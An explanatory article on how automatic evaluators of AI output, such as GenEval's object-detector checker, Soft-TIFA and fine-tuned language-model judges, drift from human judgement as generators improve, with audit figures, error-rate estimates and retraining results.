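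For summaries by 2026 models, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for five judges: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Each judge scored six summaries of the same source, one by a person and one by each of the five models. On faithfulness, the judges agreed with the human majority on 73.4% to 82.5% of pairs.

These judges are clearly better than guessing on new summaries, but the figures probably make them look better than they are. Five of the 15 pairs for each source include the human summary, which both people and judges usually rated more faithful. A judge that got 95% of those pairs right and 80% overall would be right on only 72.5% of the pairs that compare two models. The study also has no older summarisers, so it cannot show whether the judges have lost accuracy. It does have human ratings of reworded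 summaries by strong systems, so Liu and colleagues could repeat the density test on its text sources without collecting new ratings.

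## GenEval's growing gap from human judgement

Image generation allows a simpler comparison of metrics across years than translation or summarisation, where the texts, the ratings and the systems all changed. GenEval, an image-generation benchmark from 2023, has kept the same prompts and automatic checker. In 2025 researchers asked people to judge images that eight generators had made from those prompts. Compared with these judgements, GenEval's score was about 2 points too high for the oldest generator and almost 18 points too low for the newest. The researchers use the term "benchmark drift" for this growing gap between a fixed benchmark's scores and human judgement as systems change.

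### How GenEval checks an image

In *GENEVAL*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) set out to measure whether an image contains what its prompt asks for, regardless of its visual quality. They made their 553 prompts from simple templates for six tasks. The last two columns of the table show how often GenEval agreed with people in 2023 and how many images it passed from Stable Diffusion 2.1 (SD 2.1), an open generator from 2022.

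| Task | Prompts | Example | Agreement with people | SD 2.1 images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | a backpack | 95% | 98% |
| Two objects | 99 | a baseball bat and a fork | 80% | 51% |
| Counting | 80 | four microwaves | 82% | 44% |
| Colour | 94 | a blue carrot | 81% | 85% |
| Position | 100 | a toothbrush below a pizza | 82% | 7% |
| Two coloured objects | 100 | a green tennis racket and a black dog | 80% | 17% |

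The checker first runs an object detector, Mask2Former, which outlines each object it recognises and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector was trained on COCO, a set of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of everyday object, and the prompts use the same 80 kinds. GenEval ignores detections scored below 0.3, or below 0.9 in the counting task, where the detector tended to report too many objects.

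To check an object's colour, GenEval crops the image to the object, turns the background grey and passes the result to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP picks the best match from phrases such as "a photo of a red bicycle", one for each possible colour.

For position, GenEval compares the centres of the boxes around the two objects. Object B is to the right of object A if

x_B > x_A + 0.1(w_A + w_B)

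where x is the horizontal position of a box's centre and w is its width. If A is 100 pixels wide with its centre at 200, and B is 300 pixels wide, B's centre must be beyond 240. The margin prevents GenEval from seeing a direction in two objects that almost coincide.

An image passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt. GenEval's overall score is the average pass rate across the six tasks.

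Ghosh and colleagues used human labels to choose settings, such as the 0.9 threshold, and to validate the result, but nobody trained these models on ratings of generated images. Five people labelled each of 1,200 images. A third of the images came from SD 2.1, a third came from IF-XL, a stronger generator, and a third were real images retrieved from the web. GenEval agreed with people on 83% of the images, while two people agreed with each other on 88%. Of the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval matched them on 91%.

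But GenEval's average scores were already lower than people's. It scored the retrieved images at 35% against people's 42%, SD 2.1 at 50% against 57%, and IF-XL at 61% against 72%. It ranked the three in the same order as people did, but the gap was largest for the best generator, IF-XL.

### The 2025 audit

GenEval became a standard test, and developers often presented gains of 2 or 3 points as progress. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether GenEval's scores still matched human judgement as well as they had in 2023. The team collected one image per prompt from each of eight generators. Six of these were trained to work with rewritten prompts, which add detail to the original, so the team collected a second set from those six using rewritten prompts. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, for a total of 23,226 annotations, and the majority judgement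 was used. All three agreed on 85% of the images.

The table gives the results without rewriting, as percentages of images judged correct. Kamath and colleagues calculated the gaps before rounding.

| Generator | People | GenEval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 |
| SD XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 |
| SD 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 |
| SD 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 |
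| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 |

The newest generators have little left to improve on these prompts. With prompt rewriting, people accepted 94.8% to 96.7% of the images from each of the last four generators in the table, while GenEval's scores for them ranged from 79.6% to 87.2%. A developer who saw only the GenEval scores would have thought the models still failed on about one basic prompt in six. For Gemini with rewritten prompts, GenEval rejected 17.9% of the images and people rejected only 3.3%, so people must have accepted at least 82% of the images that GenEval rejected.

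GenEval also misranks the best generators. It ranks Gemini below both Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people rank Gemini first. In the human scores, Gemini leads Qwen-Image by only about four images, so those two are effectively tied, but it leads Bagel by 5.4 points. With rewriting, GenEval ranks Gemini fourth of six, behind SD 3.5 large, while people again rank it first.

A correlation across all eight generators in the table would hide this. GenEval's scores and human scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.98, because both put the old generators far below the new ones. GenEval puts only 3 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, but two of those would matter most to a team choosing among the best generators.

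*Boogu-Image-0.1* (Boogu Team, 2026) reports similar reversals among newer generators. GPT-Image-2 ranked first of six in a public preference vote but only around the middle on GenEval. One version of the team's own model scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the stronger version it released scored 0.85. This is weaker evidence than the audit because people may prefer an image for its beauty or realism, which GenEval isn't meant to measure. A generator can therefore win the vote and lose on GenEval even if the checker makes no errors. The team also blames saturation and test prompts that leak into training data.

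### Two explanations for the gap

Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to a change in the generated images. COCO's photographs of dining tables usually show them from above, with chairs or people around them. GenEval found the table in an image by SD 2.1, but detected a bench and no dining table in an image by Bagel. In another example, Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because COCO's toothbrushes are in bathrooms or hands and its birds are often in the sky. Ghosh and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that detectors trained on photographs do badly on visually distinct art, and *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness.

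A change in the base rate could also explain the toothbrush example. GenEval found no toothbrush in SD 2.1's image for that prompt either, apparently because there was none to recognise. A checker with fixed error rates can overrate a weak generator and underrate a strong one, as in the earlier pass/fail example.

To estimate the size of this effect, let h be the share of a generator's images that people accept, f the share of those images that GenEval rejects, and p the share of the wrong images that GenEval passes. The reported score is then

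h(1 − f) + (1 − h)p

and subtracting it from the human score h gives

gap = hf − (1 − h)p

When h is low, the second term can cancel or exceed the first. When h is close to 1, the second term is almost zero and the gap approaches f.

Kamath and colleagues do not make this calculation or report f or p, but two published figures allow a rough estimate. Agreement was 83% at release, so the two kinds of error together affected 17% of images, and hf + (1 − h)p = 0.17. For SD 2.1, the audit gives h = 0.425 and hf − (1 − h)p = −0.024. Adding the two equations gives 2hf = 0.146, so f is 0.172. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2(1 − h)p = 0.194, so p is 0.169. GenEval would be wrong about 17% of the time on correct and incorrect images alike. Its score for SD 2.1 was close to people's because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled.

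If these rates never changed, the gap for Gemini would be 0.931 × 0.172 − 0.069 × 0.169, or 14.8 points, compared with the 17.7 that Kamath and colleagues found. The next table shows the same calculation for every generator. Its last column gives the value of f that would reproduce the observed gap exactly, with p held at 0.169.

| Generator | Observed gap | Gap predicted from fixed error rates | Value of f needed |
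|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 | −2.4 | −2.4 (used for the estimate) | 17% |
| SD XL | 3.1 | 2.4 | 18% |
| SD 3 medium | 5.4 | 8.7 | 13% |
| SD 3.5 large | 7.4 | 9.3 | 15% |
| Flux.1-dev | 10.1 | 8.0 | 20% |
| Bagel | 8.9 | 13.0 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 11.0 | 14.6 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 17.7 | 14.8 | 20% |

Over the seven generators not used for the estimate, the predicted gap averages 10.1 points and the observed gap 9.1. Fixed error rates can therefore explain why the gap grew, without the detector becoming less accurate. If newer images were steadily harder for it to recognise, the last column should rise from the oldest generators to the newest, but it shows no such trend.

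The estimate is fragile because it combines two studies that disagree. The 83% came from a mixture of SD 2.1, IF-XL and retrieved images. For SD 2.1 alone, raters accepted 57% of the images in 2023 and 42.5% in 2025. The 2023 study sampled only 100 prompts and asked about the number, colour and position of the objects, while the 2025 study used all the prompts and asked only whether the image matched the prompt. The 2025 raters could also judge whether one object was above another by either the scene or the flat image, but the 2023 raters had to go by the flat image.

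The 2023 figures alone give an f of about 22% and a p of about 10%, which would predict a gap of about 20 points for Gemini. The observed gap lies between the two predictions, so the base-rate explanation does not depend on the audit's figures for SD 2.1.

Error rates for each generator would settle the question. Kamath and colleagues have human verdicts on every image and can run GenEval on the same images, so they could count false rejections and false passes without new annotations. Others could also use the counts to correct published scores.

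### Why the order changed

Fixed error rates cannot explain the wrong ranking. With f and p both at 17%, the reported score is 0.17 + 0.66h. This shrinks the true difference between two generators by a third, but the better generator still ranks first because the score always rises with h. The order can reverse only if GenEval rejects one generator's correct images more often than another's, or by chance.

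Chance is unlikely to fully explain why the gap differs between models. With 553 images, each gap has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points, and Gemini's gap is 6.7 points larger than Qwen-Image's and 8.8 larger than Bagel's. GenEval must have rejected at least 19% of the Gemini images that people judged correct, because its score is 17.7 points below the human score of 93.1%, and any false passes would make the rejection rate higher. The same calculation gives a minimum of 12% for Qwen-Image.

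Something in Gemini's images therefore seems to make the detector or CLIP err more often. This supports Kamath and colleagues' claim that the look of the images matters. But the generators being compared are about the same age, so changes in images over time don't fully explain the difference.

One possible cause, suggested by the values of f in the last table, is that developers who watch their GenEval score come to favour images whose contents GenEval can recognise. f is lowest, at 13 to 15%, for SD 3 medium, SD 3.5 large, Bagel and Qwen-Image. Kamath and colleagues name the papers on Stable Diffusion 3, Bagel and Qwen-Image among those that used GenEval as a primary evaluation. The two newer generators not on that list, Flux.1-dev and Gemini, have values of 20%. Eight generators are too few to establish this cause, especially as the list is incomplete and the pattern was noticed only after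 the values had been calculated.

### A second look at rejected images

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, examined individual images that GenEval had rejected. EPIC is a system that turns a prompt into a list of requirements, checks each image against the list, and edits the image or generates a new one until the requirements are met. It scored 90.0% on GenEval. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check all 227 rejected images, and it accepted 190 of them (84%). GenEval had found no carrot in one of these, an image for "a blue carrot".

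The table breaks this down by task. Mun and colleagues' scores imply four images per prompt, or 2,212 in all, and the last column is based on that count.

| Task | Rejected by GenEval | Of these, accepted by GPT-5.5 | Accepted rejections as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 3 | 3 | 1% |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 | 4% |
| Counting | 41 | 35 | 11% |
| Colour | 41 | 29 | 8% |
| Position | 36 | 32 | 8% |
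| Two coloured objects | 90 | 75 | 19% |

GPT-5.5 is also a model, and Mun and colleagues did not check its verdict against human judgements of these images. It reviewed only the rejections, so it could raise EPIC's score but not lower it. They had some reason to doubt GenEval, because two rival methods using the same image generator scored above 96%. But the same ageing checker scored those methods too, so drift alone does not explain why EPIC scored lower.

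Mun and colleagues warn that 84% is not the share of correct images that GenEval rejects. If all 1,985 images that GenEval passed were correct, the 190 rejected images judged correct would make up 8.7% of all correct images. The share would be only slightly higher if a few of the passed images were wrong. It is about half the 17% estimated above, although these images came from a newer generator. One rival method, which made 32 images per prompt and kept the one that another model scored highest, had fewer than 4% of its images rejected for any reason. So GenEval does not necessarily misjudge recent images. Methods that select images with a second checker may keep those in which objects are easy to recognise.

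The gap could also grow because GenEval's error rate differs between tasks. False rejections seem to be most common for two coloured objects, a task on which SD 2.1 passed only 17% of the time in 2023. Most of SD 2.1's correct images came from easy tasks, where GenEval makes fewer mistakes. As generators improve on the hard tasks, a larger share of their correct images comes from prompts that GenEval often misjudges. The overall f would then rise even if the rate within each task stayed the same and the images looked no different. Distinguishing this effect from a change in the images requires error rates by task as well as by generator.

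### GenEval 2 and its scoring method

Kamath and colleagues built a successor, GenEval 2, with harder prompts and a different checker. Each of its 800 prompts has 3 to 10 "atoms", the objects, attributes, counts and relations that the image must show. For example, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven atoms. Half of the 40 kinds of object are not in COCO.

People labelled every atom in images for half of the prompts. They judged 84.4% of Gemini's atoms correct, but only 31.0% of its images had every atom right. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the highest share of fully correct images, at 35.8%. The new prompts therefore leave plenty of room for improvement and bring the base rate back down.

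The new checker, Soft-TIFA, gives a vision-language model one question about the image per atom, such as how many bicycles there are, and records the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of atoms that are correct. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n probabilities, is meant to estimate whether the whole image is correct, because one very low probability drags it down.

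For an image that Flux.1-dev made from the bicycle prompt, the model assigned probabilities of almost zero to "four" bicycles and "three" cows. It assigned 0.99 to each of the other five answers. The ordinary mean of the seven probabilities is 0.71, and the geometric mean is 0.01.

Soft-TIFA combines two older methods. TIFA also uses several questions, written by a language model, but scores each answer as either right or wrong. VQAScore uses one question about the whole prompt and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score.

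To compare the metrics, Kamath and colleagues used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring gives 50%. With Qwen3-VL as the vision-language model, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%.

The base rate does not directly affect AUROC, which makes it better than agreement for comparing generators of different strength. But a checker with a high AUROC can still give averages that are far too high or too low. Soft-TIFA's average for whole images is too high for all eight generators. For example, it is 5.2% for SD 2.1, compared with 2.5% from people, and 44.6% for Gemini, compared with 31.0%. Gemini's 13.6-point error is almost as large as GenEval's in the audit, but in the opposite direction. This error did less harm to the ranking, since Soft-TIFA put Gemini first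 and Qwen-Image second, as people did.

The geometric mean probably causes part of this error. Suppose an image gets one of seven atoms wrong, and the model gives that atom a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.99. People would score the image 0, but the geometric mean is 0.51. As generators improve, more of their failures will be near misses of this kind, so the overestimate may grow.

### Whether Soft-TIFA drifts more slowly

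Kamath and colleagues tested for drift with three vision-language models of different ages: Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). They measured AUROC separately for each of the eight image generators. With VQAScore, each model did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. The drop was smaller with Soft-TIFA. The overall figures also show that Soft-TIFA depends less on having the newest model.

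| Vision-language model | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 90.6% |

This is better evidence than the GenEval gap that changes in the images matter. All the models scored the same images, so if the newer images were just harder to judge, accuracy should have fallen at the same point for every model, regardless of when the model was released.

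The comparison is less precise than it looks, though. People accepted only 2.5% of SD 2.1's images on GenEval 2, about 10 of 400, so the AUROC for that generator could easily be off by 5 points. Qwen3-VL is also so recent that there were hardly any newer generators to test it on. Soft-TIFA's advantage disappears when GPT-4o answers the questions, which suggests that the advantage depends partly on the choice of model.

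Kamath and colleagues suggest that simple questions about single atoms of a prompt are less sensitive to changes in the images than one question about the whole prompt. They also say Soft-TIFA may drift in the same way over a longer period.

Soft-TIFA already underrates images of verbs such as "chasing" and "jumping over", which could produce a similar gap. On these prompts, people gave the four strongest generators an average of 65.0%, and Soft-TIFA gave them 31.4%. Even if Soft-TIFA gave no credit to incorrect images, correct ones would be getting less than half the credit they deserve. This has little effect on the scores of weak generators, which seldom draw the action correctly, but it can lower Gemini's score much more, because people scored it at 86.7% on verbs.

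The room for improvement on GenEval 2 has also begun to shrink. In 2026, EPIC raised its base generator's score from 34.2% to 71.5%, as measured by Soft-TIFA's geometric mean. Mun and colleagues did not have people check those images, but they ran a blinded human comparison on 200 prompts from another benchmark, DrawBench. People showed no statistically significant preference for EPIC's images over the base generator's, either for quality or for matching the prompt. DrawBench's prompts are less formulaic, so the gain on GenEval 2 may still be real, but measuring how much of it comes from better images would require human labels like those of 2025.

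## Fine-tuned language-model judges on responses from stronger models

GenEval's object detector stayed the same while image generators improved, but developers can update a fine-tuned judge (a language model trained further on labelled judgements) by retraining it on answers from newer models. Teams often prefer such a judge to a prompted commercial model because it can match or beat the larger model's accuracy at a much smaller size. However, in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Bu and colleagues found that fine-tuned judges did very well on test sets from their own domain, sometimes better than GPT-4, but generalised less well.

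In a study of the "shelf life" of fine-tuned judges, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, researchers trained judges on answers from weaker models and tested them on answers from stronger ones. They then measured how much retraining on the stronger models' answers helped.

### Simulating newer models

The main test used DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Nine open models each answered every problem 20 times. The researchers measured each model's strength by the share of its answers that were correct, and the models fell into two clearly separate groups.

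| Group | Models | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Ministral-8B | 17% to 26% |
| Strong | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B | 42% to 50% |

The weak group represents current models and the strong group represents future ones. The stronger answers here come from different models, whereas the good and bad translations in BLEURT's skewed split came from the same generation of systems. The groups follow release order only roughly, since Ministral-8B, a weak model, came out in October 2024, a month after two of the strong models. All nine models came out between June 2024 and March 2025, so the simulated progress covers less than a year.

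A judge receives a problem and two answers, one correct and one incorrect, and has to pick the correct one. Both answers come from the same model, because otherwise a judge could learn that answers in one model's style are usually right and pick those without checking the mathematics. Each pair has exactly one correct answer, so a change in the base rate of correct answers cannot affect the result.

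Weak and strong models answered problems from the same pool, which is meant to keep the questions constant. However, the researchers dropped a problem for any model whose 20 attempts at it were all right or all wrong. This would remove more easy problems for strong models and more hard ones for weak models, so the pairs from strong models may still involve somewhat harder mathematics.

Judges tend to favour one position, either first or second, so each judge saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the correct answer both times. A judge that picked at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score 0%.

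### Three training methods

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as judges. They did not train any judge on its own answers, because models may favour their own writing. For each training pair, GPT-4o wrote several explanations, each ending in a verdict, and the researchers used the known answer to identify the correct verdicts.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to reproduce the explanations that led to right verdicts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a good explanation and a bad one for the same pair, and trains the judge to make the good one relatively more likely. Its loss is

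−log σ(β[log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad))])

where p is the probability that the judge now gives to a text, p₀ is the probability that it gave before training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With β at 0.1, as in the main experiments, doubling the probability of the good explanation and halving that of the bad one lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.626. The third method adds the SFT and DPO losses together with equal weight.

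The training data included only pairs on which GPT-4o gave both right and wrong verdicts. This would exclude any pair whose error GPT-4o never caught, which limits what a judge can learn from retraining on strong models' answers.

### How accuracy changes on stronger answers

Each method produced one judge trained on weak models' answers, J_weak, and one trained on strong models' answers, J_strong. Writing Acc_strong(J_weak) for the accuracy of the first judge on strong answers, the study defines three differences:

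FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

FutureProof measures how an old judge's accuracy changes when it grades answers from newer, stronger models. RefreshAdvantage measures how much retraining the judge improves its accuracy on those answers, and BackCompatibility measures how retraining changes its accuracy on the older models' answers.

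The next table gives the accuracy of Mistral-24B, in percent, on problems that were not in the training data.

| Training | J_weak, weak answers | J_weak, strong answers | J_strong, weak answers | J_strong, strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47.49 | 46.57 | 45.85 | 47.70 |
| DPO | 68.56 | 65.36 | 66.30 | 69.73 |
| SFT and DPO | 71.41 | 65.21 | 68.52 | 71.14 |

In the DPO row, FutureProof is −3.20 points (65.36 − 68.56), RefreshAdvantage is 4.37 (69.73 − 65.36), and BackCompatibility is −2.26 (66.30 − 68.56). A developer who had validated the combined method on weak answers would have expected 71% but got 65%.

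The table below shows the results of the same calculation for all three judges. The fourth column shows how the same model's accuracy changed from weak to strong answers without fine-tuning.

| Judge | Training | FutureProof | Change without training | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.15 | −3.03 | 0.30 | −1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.47 | −3.03 | 6.97 | 0.20 |
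| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT and DPO | −3.18 | −3.03 | 3.98 | −0.87 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.02 | −4.67 | 1.99 | −3.31 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.55 | −4.67 | 4.29 | 0.74 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT and DPO | −3.46 | −4.67 | 7.60 | 2.10 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.92 | −2.72 | 1.13 | −1.64 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.20 | −2.72 | 4.37 | −2.26 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT and DPO | −6.20 | −2.72 | 5.93 | −2.89 |

Each test set has about 2,500 pairs, so FutureProof has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The two smallest falls could easily be due to chance. All nine results are negative, but they are not fully independent, because the three judges built on the same model share their test pairs.

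### Whether training on weak answers misled the judges

The researchers conclude that judges do not generalise reliably to stronger models' answers. Models that had not been fine-tuned on weak models' answers also lost accuracy, with Mistral-24B falling from 40.75% to 38.03%. This makes it doubtful that the fine-tuned judges lost accuracy because they had learned to spot weak models' faults and then looked for them in answers that no longer had them.

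Averaged over the nine cases, the trained judges fell by 3.6 points from weak to strong answers and the untrained ones by 3.5. For Mistral-24B with DPO, training on weak answers added 27.8 points on weak answers and 27.3 on strong ones, so almost all the benefit carried over. Ministral-8B with DPO fell less than its untrained version. Mistral-24B with the combined method fell 3.5 points more than the untrained model, the clearest case of a trained judge falling further. The standard error of that comparison is roughly 1.5 to 2 points, and one gap of this size among nine comparisons is not very surprising.

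Strong answers seem to be harder to judge for a model that has not trained on such answers, but the right training data can remove this disadvantage. When Mistral-24B was trained with DPO on strong answers (J_strong), it scored higher on strong answers than on weak ones. The average accuracy of J_weak and J_strong is 67.4% on weak answers and 67.5% on strong ones.

The results best fit the explanation that J_weak's training left something out, rather than teaching it something wrong. What it learned still works on strong answers, but it lacks something that J_strong learned, perhaps how to find an error in an otherwise orderly solution. RefreshAdvantage measures this gap better than FutureProof because both judges score the same pairs. FutureProof compares two different sets of pairs, so it also includes any difference in their difficulty.

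The study repeated the experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, with Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as judges. FutureProof was again negative in every case, but only by 0.1 to 1.8 points. It averaged −0.9 for the trained judges and −1.4 for the untrained ones, so the trained judges again fell no further than the untrained ones.

The researchers suggest that judges lose less accuracy on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions. That may be right, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro was also lower from the start. Ministral-8B without training scored 27% there, close to the 25% expected from random guessing, and accuracy near that level cannot fall much further.

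### Retraining on the stronger models' answers

Retraining improved accuracy on strong answers in all nine mathematics cases, by an average of 4.1 points, and in all six MMLU-Pro cases, by an average of 2.7. SFT alone gave small gains, at most 2 points on either dataset. Retraining is a useful remedy and also a way to test the old judge. If a judge trained on new answers clearly beats the old one on those answers, the old judge was missing something. Otherwise, either the old judge was adequate or the training method could not teach the difference.

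The text of the study overstates one result on mathematics. It reports that retraining with DPO improved Mistral-24B by 7.6 points and the 8B model by 4.3, and concludes that larger judges benefit more from fresh data. The study's table of accuracies shows gains of 4.37 and 4.29, which do not support that conclusion. The 7.60 figure is the 8B model's gain with the combined method. The error is still in the conference version. On MMLU-Pro, the larger judge did gain more than the 8B model under every method, by 0.7 to 1.2 points.

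The study also describes retrained judges as "drop-in replacements" for older ones. On mathematics, retraining lowered accuracy on weak answers by an average of 1.1 points, and Mistral-24B lost accuracy there under all three methods. On MMLU-Pro, the retrained judges averaged 0.7 points better even on weak answers, which suggests that the strong models' answers were better training material in general.

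Two judges with similar average accuracy can still give different verdicts. The two Mistral-24B judges trained with DPO were right on 68.56% and 66.30% of the weak pairs. One would be right and the other wrong on only 2.3% of pairs if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, and on 65.1% if their mistakes never overlapped. BackCompatibility is the same in both cases, but a team that compares this year's scores with last year's needs to know how often the judges disagree.

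Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, treat replacing a judge as a problem of measurement validity, because a new judge can change a score even when the answers stay the same. They examine two ordinary upgrades, to a larger model in the same family and to a provider's next release. A team can protect its comparisons by keeping old answers and scoring them with both judges before retiring the old one.

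### Continuing the old judge's training

A developer may not need to retrain a judge from scratch if the old one can be trained a little further on new answers. The researchers tried this with DPO, giving each J_weak one pass over the strong models' answers. They report that the advantage of retraining from scratch "largely disappears", but their accuracies on the strong models' answers to new problems do not support this.

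| Judge | Weak answers only | Weak, then strong answers | Strong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.94 | 37.22 | 40.91 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.86 | 54.84 | 59.15 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.36 | 66.08 | 69.73 |

The study defines the remaining advantage of retraining from scratch as the last column minus the middle one, which gives 3.7, 4.3 and 3.7 points. Its chart instead shows 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7, which match the middle column minus the first. The chart therefore shows how much the extra training improved the old judge. A value near zero means that the extra training barely improved it, not that retraining from scratch was unnecessary.

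The study's other evidence for continued training is that FutureProof moved closer to zero for all three judges. For Llama-3.1-8B this was a real improvement, since accuracy on strong answers rose by 3.3 points. For Ministral-8B, FutureProof went from −1.55 to −0.44 only because accuracy on weak answers fell by 1.1 points while accuracy on strong answers stayed the same. A judge can therefore appear more future-proof by becoming less accurate on weak answers, so anyone who uses this measure should also report both accuracies.

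Continued training may still be worthwhile if it runs for longer. The continued judges saw the strong answers once, while the judges trained from scratch saw them three times. The results also depended on β. The figures above use a β of 1.0, which keeps a model closer to where it started than 0.1 does. At 0.1, Mistral-24B's accuracy on strong answers dropped to 62.37%, below the old judge's.

### New questions

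The researchers also tested the judges on new answers to problems that had appeared in training. Mistral-24B, trained with DPO on weaker models' answers, scored 76.57% on such answers to problems seen in training and 68.56% on those to new problems. This drop of 8.0 points is more than twice the 3.2 points the judge lost on stronger models' answers.

The untrained model's accuracy was 41.00% on the first set of problems and 40.75% on the second, so the two sets were about equally hard. Nearly all of the 8-point difference must therefore come from training on those particular problems. The judge had presumably learned some of the answers, or methods that suited the problems.

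Reusing old questions to test a new judge can inflate the estimated gain from retraining. Retraining Mistral-24B with DPO appeared to gain 7.0 points on strong answers to familiar problems, compared with 4.4 on new problems. New benchmarks usually arrive with new models, so a judge is likely to face new problems and answers from new models at the same time.

### Verifiers that accept strong models' mistakes

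*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also varied the strength of the models that wrote the answers. It shares some authors with the shelf-life study, so the two are not fully independent. Its judges are verifiers that were not fine-tuned for this work. Each reads one solution at a time, writes out its reasoning and accepts or rejects the solution. Fifteen models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, served as both generators and verifiers on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 knowledge and reasoning questions.

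Verifiers accepted most correct solutions from every generator, and even more from strong ones. How often they rejected wrong solutions depended heavily on the generator. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues measured this only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so a difference in problems does not explain the drop. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family and may miss the same errors, which could exaggerate the drop in this example. But the same pattern appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier.

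Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other errors visible on the surface. Strong generators more often made one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues used a separate language model to look for surface errors and found fewer as generators improved. They report that the effect extends to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

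Zhou and colleagues' results, like those of the untrained baseline in the shelf-life study, indicate that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. The drops differ greatly in size, 51 points against about 3, but much of the difference may come from the task. If better writing makes all of a strong model's solutions more convincing, a verifier will accept more correct and more incorrect ones. In a pairwise test, both answers benefit equally, so the judge can still prefer the right one.

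For a rough calculation, suppose a verifier scores each solution and accepts those above a fixed threshold, and that scores for right and wrong solutions follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that it accepts 80% of the weak generator's correct solutions and 97% of the strong one's, figures assumed here to fit the reported trend. If it rejects 68% of the weak generator's wrong solutions and 17% of the strong one's, then given one right and one wrong solution, it would pick the right one 82% of the time for the weak generator and 74% for the strong one. The 51-point drop in rejections would correspond to an 8-point drop in pairwise accuracy.

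The difference matters to anyone who uses a judge to measure a model's accuracy. If a strong generator solves 70% of problems and the verifier accepts 97% of its correct solutions and 83% of its wrong ones, the reported accuracy is 0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 83%, or 93%. This verifier would overrate a strong reasoning model by 23 points, whereas GenEval's fixed checker underrated the best image generators. A judge that passes a pairwise test on strong answers may still be unfit for pass/fail grading.

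Using a larger verifier does not reliably solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the generators got stronger, because both verifiers missed more mistakes. Extra capability also brought little improvement on the hardest problems. These findings are compatible with the shelf-life study, in which retraining improved judges by changing the training answers while keeping the judge the same size. But those gains have only been shown for judges choosing between two answers.

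Verifiers also have trouble with correct solutions to hard problems. They tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a verifier that gets the problem wrong may reject a correct solution. When verifiers rejected correct solutions to hard mathematics problems, 39.1% of the rejections involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution. Such errors could become more common if future models solve problems that their judges cannot.

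### Other evidence on new answers

Not all fine-tuned judges perform worse on newer outputs. Of the trained summary checkers that Tamber and colleagues tested, only Bespoke-MiniCheck maintained its performance on summaries by large language models.

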